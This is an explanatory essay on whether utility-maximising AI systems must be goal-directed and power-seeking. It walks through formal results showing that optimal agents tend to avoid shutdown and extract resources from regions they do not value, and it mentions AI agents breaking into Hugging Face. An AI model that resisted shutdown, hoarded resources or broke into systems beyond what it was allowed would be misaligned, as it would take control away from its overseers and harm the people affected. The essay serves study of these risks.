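Suppose the object takes 20 steps along a corridor towards one balloon and away from the other three. Under the agent hypothesis, this path has a probability of 1/21 if that balloon is the goal, or about 1/84 after averaging over all four balloons. Under the device hypothesis, its probability is 1/1771. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore about 95 per cent.

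The table shows some of the paths that Orseau and colleagues tested. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower score means a higher probability, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
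| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The system in the last row is close to Shah's twitching robot with a random number generator in its motors. Its probability of being a device is 0.92. But neither hypothesis predicts its moves well, since giving every move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.63. That probability comes from a single run in which the device hypothesis did slightly less badly.

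A robot that twitches in a regular pattern gives a clearer result. Suppose it alternates between stepping left and right for 20 moves in an open space. It meets two situations ten times each, so D is (1/286)², or about 1 in 82,000. For any balloon, exactly one of the two moves brings the robot closer, so half its moves are mistakes. If each cell has one best move, G is about 1 in 229 billion, so the evidence favours the device hypothesis by nearly three million to one.

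The robot counts as a device because the utility function that rewards exactly its own movements is not among the four. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that admits every computable utility function and gives longer ones less weight. However, a device can contain a general-purpose planner, so describing any agent as a device adds only a fixed amount to the length of the description. Penalising devices for computing time makes the distinction sharper, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time its planning takes. To address this, they double the penalty for the length of the utility function.

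Such choices affect the verdict, which Orseau and colleagues accept is subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal workings.

The measure also sets a lower bar than Shah's criterion. *Agents and Devices* gives the example of the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. It works through a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description. By the same reasoning, Shah's table of noughts-and-crosses moves could count as an agent as long as nobody reversed the rules.

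If we define goal-directedness this way, the third step of the chain fails as a general claim. A system counts as goal-directed only if some utility function both fits its behaviour and predicts it better than a mechanical description does, after allowing for how many functions were available to choose from.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal hypothesis with random guessing instead of with a mechanism. Their main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs one way or the other. They calculate its *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as follows:

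1. Choose the decision to examine and the *target variable* that the system might care about. Here these are the mouse's direction and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function of the target, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
3. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. With one decision, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it is a random guess, and as β grows it settles on the best action.
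4. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and measure how much better the prediction is than guessing.

For a single decision, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

where π_β is the policy from step 3 and E is the average over the mouse's real behaviour. With several decisions, the terms are added together.

If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's action is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the same utility function predicts its actions equally well when β is negative.

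If nobody knows what the system might be maximising, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of the target variable.

The twitching robot's score depends on how it twitches and which target we choose:

- If it chooses every action with equal probability, it scores 0 for any utility function.
- If it twitches in a fixed pattern and the target is its own movements, it gets the maximum score, because some utility function predicts every movement.
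- If it twitches in a fixed pattern and the target is a balloon too far away to reach, it scores 0, because nothing it does affects the target.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score when the target is its own actions, and that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. They instead leave the system's actions out of the target and use something like world states.

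That doesn't always exclude the robot. Suppose it steps back and forth between two neighbouring cells on an open grid and can't stand still, and a utility function gives 1 for being in either cell and 0 for being anywhere else. Each step the robot takes is the only one that keeps it in those two cells, so it again gets the maximum score. A person still has to choose targets, or a class of utility functions, that resemble real goals, which is the problem the commenter and Ngo were discussing.

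The score measures evidence of optimisation, so it also depends on how hard the goal is. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent try to reach a goal square on a grid while wind pushed it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because more policies would have done well. An agent can therefore maximise an easily satisfied utility function and still score low for it. But the score stayed high when they searched over many utility functions, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy.

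They also prove that if a system can affect its target only through some intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. For example, a system that is goal-directed towards next week's state of the world must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. The theorem would apply to an instrumental goal such as money only if every way of influencing the target went through money.

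With this definition, the third step of the chain holds under certain conditions. If a system's policy is the only one that maximises some utility function of the target, the system is as goal-directed towards that target as possible. But someone has to choose the target first, and if it includes the system's own actions, the conclusion is true but trivial. MEG also covers only the situations tested, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue the same goal in new ones.

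### How far language models use their abilities

A system might fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. (Shah is one of the co-authors.) They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

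GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

The researchers test a model on parts of the task separately to estimate its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm and the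 model's 16.5 cm (invented figures), GD would be (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

In the first of three other tasks, the model was told the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as equal as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. The third also required the model to measure the blocks. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

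Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking more.

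The results suggest that goal-directedness is different from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build, so its goal-directedness on that task was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

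Low scores might arise because models get worse in long conversations. Everitt and colleagues tested this by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length doesn't fully explain the low scores. It is harder to rule out that training taught the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model with the goals of building a tall tower and keeping its answer short has a reason to stop measuring. A model could therefore score low while maximising a utility function that differs from the goal in the prompt.

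This measure concerns a different link from the one in the chain. A system that maximises some utility function scores high only if that function favours the goal someone gave the system. The twitching robot has no meaningful score, because it does no better than chance on the subtasks, so the numerator and denominator are both about zero.

The measure also doesn't cover goals from other sources. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that in the Hugging Face break-in, another AI agent, not a human, gave hundreds of agents the goal of hacking the site.

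### Looking inside a model

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act, because these models often made up the environment's responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The study examined the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, which is closer to what Ngo wants.

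The model's moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

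They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict what was in each cell of the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right about 70 per cent of the time, and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers used the decoded grids to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with its internal representation of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

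That suggests many of the failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the model's behaviour by altering the activity they had decoded, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

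*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a broader test, FIT-Eval, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part grades how stable a system's goals are when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The lowest level, where the twitching robot would be, is for purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal, and the highest is for a system that directs itself across different contexts.

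None of this work has settled what a goal is. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still treats defining "goal" and "belief" precisely as an open problem for mathematicians. It notes that researchers can meanwhile track agency without defining a goal, by measuring the difficulty of the tasks a system completes about half the time.

### Context-dependent drives

The essay with the example of someone who cares about dogs and diamonds also argues against "strong coherence", the idea that an intelligent system's choices are well described as maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function over world states. Its author thinks that no animal fits this description, that deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that does, and that strong coherence may be unnatural for any general intelligence. The author calls all of this low-confidence speculation.

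The main evidence comes from humans and other mammals. Fear, play, friendship and love helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Mammals seem to value these things for their own sake, although evolution might have produced animals that cared only about reproduction and treated everything else as a means to it. Which of these things matters most to them depends on their situation. The author explains this by proposing that intelligent systems repeat the kinds of thinking that were associated with success while evolution or training was shaping them. Even a committee whose members have fixed utility functions, like the pair sharing a pizza, is a poor model of a person, because people's preferences change over time and their relative strength depends on the context.

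Commenters raised several objections:

- A sufficiently capable system would notice that its drives were a mess and refine them into something like a utility function, so as to get more of what it wants. Animals are poor evidence because they can't rewrite themselves.
- Even if such a system left its own drives alone, it could build a separate machine that maximises expected utility. One way would be to put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans and picks the best.
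- Humans may be incoherent only because they are the first species able to build advanced technology. Building a more coherent successor is quicker than evolving into one.
- Full coherence is computationally intractable, so the issue is how coherent a system is. A superintelligent system that fell very slightly short of the ideal would be just as dangerous.

The author replied that the first objection assumes what it needs to prove, and said they would refuse a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser. The author also addressed building a separate machine, arguing that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly and that search processes such as training don't produce maximisers. The commenter answered that people or AI systems might be able to design one directly within a few years.

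The objection about separate machines seems the strongest, because it could hold even if the essay is right about humans and trained systems. But showing that someone could build a maximiser doesn't show that anyone will. The evidence from mammals likewise shows that considerable intelligence can coexist with context-dependent drives, but not that those drives would survive in a system able to rewrite itself.

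If the essay is right, the third step of the chain doesn't apply to most intelligent systems, because they don't maximise a single utility function of the relevant kind. They could still have goals. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that first heads for the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3, where a lower score means a better fit. An observer who considered only devices and agents with fixed goals would have classed the object as a device, although it was pursuing a balloon most of the time.

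## If resources can be turned into utility

The twitching robot maximises a utility function but has no use for anything it doesn't already have. An argument from expected utility maximisation to danger therefore needs another premise that excludes such systems. One candidate is that the system can turn extra resources into utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state this premise mathematically and prove what follows from it. They wanted to test Omohundro's claim about basic drives and to answer people who expect a powerful AI system to leave humans alone.

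### A world divided into regions

The model divides the universe into a fixed number of regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step:

1. The agent shares out its resources among the regions, and can keep some back.
2. It picks an action in each region. The resources it has put there determine which actions are available. Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one option.
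3. The action and the region's present state determine the region's next state, and also which resources come out of it.

A resource is anything that makes further actions possible, such as fuel, a machine or a technique. The model can represent space travel by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until the agent has spent the resources needed to get there.

When the last step is over, the agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region's final state:

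U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows the strategy that makes this total largest. Nothing in the model happens by chance and the agent foresees every consequence, so its expected utility equals its actual utility.

Two of these choices matter later. First, utility depends on the final world state, which excludes Shah's "1 for following the policy" function unless the state contains a log of the agent's actions. Second, extra resources never do harm, because the agent can leave them unused.

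### The theorem

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region 2, meaning that its utility there is the same whatever state the region is in. Let u be the most utility it can get from all the other regions without taking anything from region 2. Theorem 2 assumes that some plan for region 2 meets three conditions:

- It produces new resources and gives back any that it borrows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a *cheap lunch*. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later repay it.
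- It borrows only resources that the agent isn't using elsewhere.
- The new resources make possible a plan for the other regions that is worth strictly more than u.

The conclusion is that every optimal strategy includes an action that extracts resources from region 2.

To prove this, let c be the agent's constant utility for region 2. If the agent extracts nothing there, it gets at most u from the other regions, so its total is at most u + c. If it combines the cheap lunch with the better plan, its total is more than u + c. So no strategy that extracts nothing from region 2 can be optimal.

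For example, suppose an agent cares only about region 1, where it can reach a utility of 5. Region 2 contains a forest, and burning it would supply enough energy to raise region 1 to 8. If burning is the only way to get resources from region 2, every optimal plan burns the forest. The agent does not dislike the forest. It would make the same choice if it assigned region 2 a utility of 100 in every state, because it would then be comparing total utilities of 105 and 108.

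The conclusion is weaker if there are several ways to extract the resources. If the agent could also reach 8 by buying firewood from people in region 2, the theorem would imply only that it does one or the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and expect such an agent to trade as long as trading brings in more than force would. That is a reasonable hope only while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

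A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates the model. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X, or it can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may give some regions more weight than others.

Suppose region A is 0000, region H is 1010, and the agent starts with no energy and cares only about A. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to flip the other two, and ends with two 1s. It therefore burns all of H, which lets it flip every bit in A and end with four 1s.

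### When the conclusion fails

Changing the forest example shows how much depends on the premise.

| Case | Total if the agent leaves the forest | Total if it burns the forest | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 8 | Burn |
| Utility in region 1 can't exceed 5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Burning costs the agent 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Leave |
| A standing forest is worth 2 to the agent | 7 | 8 | Burn |
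| A standing forest is worth 4 to the agent | 9 | 8 | Leave |

With a cap of 5, the agent is indifferent between burning the forest and sparing it. For this situation, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the weaker result that if a cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

A cap also offers less protection when the agent is uncertain of reaching it. Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of reaching 5 and otherwise gets nothing, so its expected utility is 4.5. If the energy from the forest would raise that chance to 95 per cent, expected utility rises to 4.75 and the agent burns the forest. A related idea is an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because one sure way to pass the threshold is to build a powerful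 maximiser.

The case with a cost of 3.5 falls outside the theorem, because a cheap lunch can't have lasting costs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that the costs would exceed the gains on Earth. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds around 100 million joules, about ten days' worth of sunlight. But these figures measure only the gain. The model doesn't estimate how well people could defend themselves, which the cost depends on.

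The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant in the universe that powerful agents would have no reason to bother humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take the resources in space and then take Earth's as well, provided Earth's yield more than extracting them uses up. This reply works only if the agent still has a use for more, so abundance elsewhere can protect a region if the agent can reach its maximum utility without that region. Suppose the most utility the agent can ever get is 8, and a lifeless region 3 could supply all the energy it needs. Then u is already 8 without the forest, so the third condition fails for region 2 and the agent has no need to burn anything there.

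The last two rows of the table concern an agent that values region 2 as it stands. A commenter on Shah's essay thought the theorem applied only to agents that were completely indifferent to humans or actively against them. That is true of Theorem 2, but Theorem 3 also covers agents that care to some extent. If the difference between a region's best and worst states matters less to the agent than the gain elsewhere, every optimal strategy still extracts the region's resources. In the example the gain is 3, so the forest is guaranteed to be safe only if the agent values it at more than 3. At exactly 3, the agent could go either way.

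An agent may also disrupt a region it cares about. In the Bit Universe, suppose the agent gives each 1 in region H three quarters of the weight of a 1 in region A. Its best plan is then to burn the two 0s in H and one bit in A, and use the energy to flip the other three bits in A. H ends up as 1X1X, so anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern would have lost half of it.

The theorem does not apply to the twitching robot. The robot already gets the maximum utility under the function Shah constructs for it, so extra resources could not make a better plan possible.

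### Useful and pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this step of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

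This is consistent with the theorems. In the terms of Theorem 3, Thorstad cares more about what happens to the bank's customers than about the money. He objects that nobody has shown that AI systems are different, and describes two ways they might be. A system might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might value some other goal so much that achievable progress on it would outweigh even a proper concern for humans. These possibilities correspond to the two sides of the inequality in Theorem 3, but the theorem doesn't establish how large either side will be in a real system.

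In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) draws a similar conclusion about the model itself. He thinks the result is about how an agent trades off the things it values, and adds little to what philosophers already knew about such trade-offs.

His evidence that AI systems will give enough weight to humans is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it, but it is weak evidence about what a system will do when it comes up with its own plans during a long task. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks after Thorstad's paper appeared, even though they had presumably been trained on plenty of text explaining why people shouldn't break into computers.

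### An axiom against giving money away

Filan proposed a different way to connect coherence with resources. He had in mind theorems that start from the *axiom* that an agent won't hand over unlimited money for nothing.

Shah's counterexamples are still a problem for the axiom. One donor trusts the recipient to do more good with the money, and the other values the recipient's happiness. Both pursue their goals sensibly, yet the axiom would rule them out. The natural repair is to count the good done or the recipient's happiness as a return. But if anything the agent values can count as a return, then an agent that values handing over money gets one too, and the axiom no longer excludes anything.

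The axiom also includes systems that it ought to exclude, because not giving money away is different from trying to get more of it. A rock never agrees to give anyone a dollar, and neither does the twitching robot, except perhaps by accident.

The axiom seems obvious because we usually imagine an agent that could use the money. An agent certain to reach its maximum utility of 5 could give away everything it doesn't need and lose nothing by its own standards. To explain why giving money away would be a mistake, we have to assume that the agent can turn money into utility, which is the premise the axiom was supposed to replace.

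### Goals or the world

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will "seem trivial" to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. Most of the conclusion of Theorem 2 is already in its third condition. If the best plan available without region 2's resources is worse than some plan that uses them, an agent that always picks the best plan will use them. The proof is still useful because it identifies what someone who denies the conclusion has to reject. But it supports only the fourth step of the chain, from having goals to gathering resources, and not the third, from maximising expected utility to having goals, because the model starts with an agent that cares about how certain regions end up.

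Shah gave a similar premise as an example of what coherence arguments lack, that there is some resource the agent has no intrinsic preferences about. This isn't quite enough, because the agent also needs a use for the resource, and the twitching robot has no use for coal even though it meets Shah's premise by having no preferences about it.

Whether it has one depends on both its goals and its circumstances. The agent with a cap of 5 differs from the agent that can reach 8 only in its goals, while adding the cost of 3.5 changes only an agent's circumstances. It also depends on what the system can do. One commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that chess and Go programs have become superhuman without shutting down other programs on the same computer, although more computing power would help them win. A program whose only actions are chess moves cannot shut down other programs.

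Another commenter described how such a program might still get extra computing power. Suppose it searches so widely early in a game that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs to free memory, which lets the chess program search more deeply for the rest of the game. If this wins more games, training could reinforce the habit, even though the program has no representation of the other programs. This is speculative, and the commenter admitted that in some designs the benefit might be too small to distinguish from random variation. But it means that a list of a system's official actions may not show every resource it can get.

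The premise also holds only in some situations. Once the agent in the forest example has reached 8, it has no reason to touch another region unless that region's resources would take it above 8. Filan's question about how often we should treat a system as maximising "utility in resources" is about a stronger condition, that more resources are nearly always better for the agent. He and Shah both expected this to fit at least some powerful systems, but neither derived it from a theorem.

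Even "more resources" can be hard to define. In the model, an agent clearly has more only if it has everything it had before and something else. If it must choose between a forest and a river, neither option contains the other, and which is better depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney (2025) discusses a similar problem with power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

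Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources when doing so yields more resources than it uses and opens up new actions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* likewise cites their paper as suggesting that the vast majority of utility functions reward control over the future, given an assumption about what those functions depend on. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply to one utility function at a time, so they don't show how many utility functions satisfy the premise, or how likely people are to build a system that has one of them.

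## If the reward function is typical

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a counting argument to study how common it is for power to be useful to an agent. It proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open. The added premise here is that a system's reward function is typical, meaning that nothing makes it especially likely to be one of the exceptions.

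### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each next state, and receives a reward that depends only on the current state. They assume the agent follows an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible, and treat this as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents".

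Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a cupboard where the robot switches off for good. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can enter any one of them and stay there. The robot therefore has one possible final state if it goes left and three possible final states if it goes right. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so the moment it spends in the corridor doesn't affect that average.

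Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.
- V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect to collect if it starts from s.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s. They subtract it because the agent is already there and can't change that.
- E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution.
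- The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The corridor has a power of 3/4, because the robot can pick whichever of the three rooms has the highest reward, and the highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average.

In this sense, an action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does. Motives and other people aren't part of the definition, so a robot that turns right to water the plants in one of the rooms seeks power just as much as one that turns right to lock everyone else out.

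### What "most reward functions" means

If the rewards come independently from one continuous distribution, each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

The theorem doesn't require rewards to be independent, or even random. If a reward function gives 9 to the cupboard on the left and 5, 4 and 1 to the rooms on the right, the robot should go left. Swapping the rewards of the cupboard and the first room makes that room worth 9 and the cupboard 5, so the robot should go right. The same swap turns every reward function that favours left into a different one that favours right, so the functions that favour left can't be in the majority.

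To define "most", Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every distinct way of reassigning its rewards to the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start with, it is optimal under at least as many of these arrangements as the alternative. In the example, the four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Six put the 9 in the cupboard and 18 put it in one of the rooms, so going right is optimal three times as often as going left. The margin is this large because the cupboard can swap rewards with any of three rooms, whereas a single possible swap would guarantee only a tie.

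The proof works only if, after some states swap labels, the robot can do on the right everything it could have done on the left. Shutdown often meets this condition easily, because researchers usually model it as a single state the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's usual score.

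This tendency is not true by definition, because seeking power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment with random rewards in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move is optimal only a third of the time, because power measures how much reward the agent can get on average, not how often a move is best.

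They also conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

### Typical of which functions?

The calculation changes if utility depends on the robot's history of actions. Suppose the robot goes left or right and then presses one of three buttons. On the right, each button takes it to a different room. On the left, it ends up switched off whichever button it presses. Three histories now begin with going left and three with going right. If each history's utility is drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the six is equally likely to be best, and the probability that going right is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

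If an agent always has k actions available and an episode lasts T steps, each first action begins the same number of possible action histories, k^(T − 1). So a random utility function over all these histories is equally likely to favour any first action, whether it leads to shutdown or great wealth.

Turner reached the same conclusion in 2021 in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, a post in his series *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that where the theorems apply, coherent preferences are some evidence that an agent will stay alive and keep its options open. But if the preferences are over full histories of actions and observations, coherence is no evidence about what the agent will do.

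The tendency returns if utility depends only on what the agent observes. Suppose the robot can move freely between the three rooms on the right for T steps, while the cupboard on the left always looks the same. Going right allows 3^T different sequences of observations, while going left allows only one. If each sequence has an independent random utility, going right is optimal with probability 9/10 when T = 2 and 243/244 when T = 5.

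These results support Filan's guess that a random utility maximiser is unlikely to be goal-directed. Filan later wondered whether he had meant the opposite, but the guess is right if "random" means chosen uniformly from all utility functions over histories of actions and observations.

Even when most utility functions favour going right, the robot may not be goal-directed. A random utility function over sequences of observations will usually make it avoid the cupboard and then visit the rooms in an arbitrary order. An onlooker could predict that it would stay switched on, but would struggle to find a goal that explained where it went next. Assuming that a reward function is typical can therefore support a prediction about shutdown without establishing the third step of the chain, from maximising expected utility to having goals.

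### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely find optimal policies, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The paper shows that the argument from swapping rewards works for a wide range of decision-makers under this weaker condition.

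For example, suppose the robot picks at random from the final states with a reward of at least 4, instead of looking for the best one. Averaged over the 24 arrangements of the rewards, it still ends up on the right three quarters of the time. So does a robot that looks for the *worst* final state, because three of the four final states are on the right.

A robot that goes left whatever the rewards are is not retargetable, and neither is the twitching robot. Changing the rewards doesn't redirect either of them, so counting reward functions doesn't help predict what they will do. A retargetable system's behaviour must already respond to the value of outcomes, so assuming retargetability assumes part of what the third step of the chain was supposed to prove.

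Turner and Tadepalli also apply their results to policies learned in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a series of rooms. To be retargetable in this game, a learning method needs some ability, because one that never gets out of the first room can't be redirected towards anything beyond it. Turner and Tadepalli warn that retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

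Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the argument to the goals a system learns. They assume that the system learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces a choice about shutting down in a new situation.

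Suppose the robot trained in a different building and learned nothing about the cupboard or the three rooms. Rearranging the rewards of those four places doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training, so all 24 arrangements are still possible. If they are equally likely, the robot goes right with probability 3/4. But training that rewarded the robot for entering the cupboard on request could rule out many of the arrangements that favour the rooms. Even when many goals fit the training equally well, the learning process may be much more likely to produce some than others.

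### What random goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, but finds that less follows from this than people expect. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a random value to every way the world could be. He calls Sia biased towards one of N options if her probability of choosing it is above 1/N, which is what it would be if she picked blindly.

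Gallow finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, keeping the agent's present desires, and choosing options that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources.

These biases can be small. Suppose Sia has three options: two that each lead to a known outcome, and a gamble that gives an even chance of two other outcomes. If the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the gamble is best with probability 7/24, or about 29 per cent, and each of the certain options is best with probability 17/48, or about 35 per cent. The gamble is less likely to be best because averaging the values of two outcomes makes a very high value less likely.

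Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. For example, if Sia's only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

One reader asked whether a bias towards having more choices would also favour survival and resources. It often would, and Gallow accepts that the biases overlap in particular decisions. But his biases may be only slightly above chance, and an option that preserves more choices doesn't always involve survival or more resources. Another reader thought that most random agents would gain control early to use it later. Gallow replied that he was confident about what he had proved, but not at all confident about what would happen in that case.

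Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that random agents seek power. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, and assumes that its utility function is drawn from a distribution with no bias towards particular outcomes. The distribution must also cover the full range of utility functions and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He then considers three ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another.

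| Sense of "more power" | What the better position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, plus room to shift the probabilities slightly in any direction | Always (with probability 1) |
| Permuted inclusion | As many lotteries of the same kind and more, once the outcomes swap labels | At least half the time |

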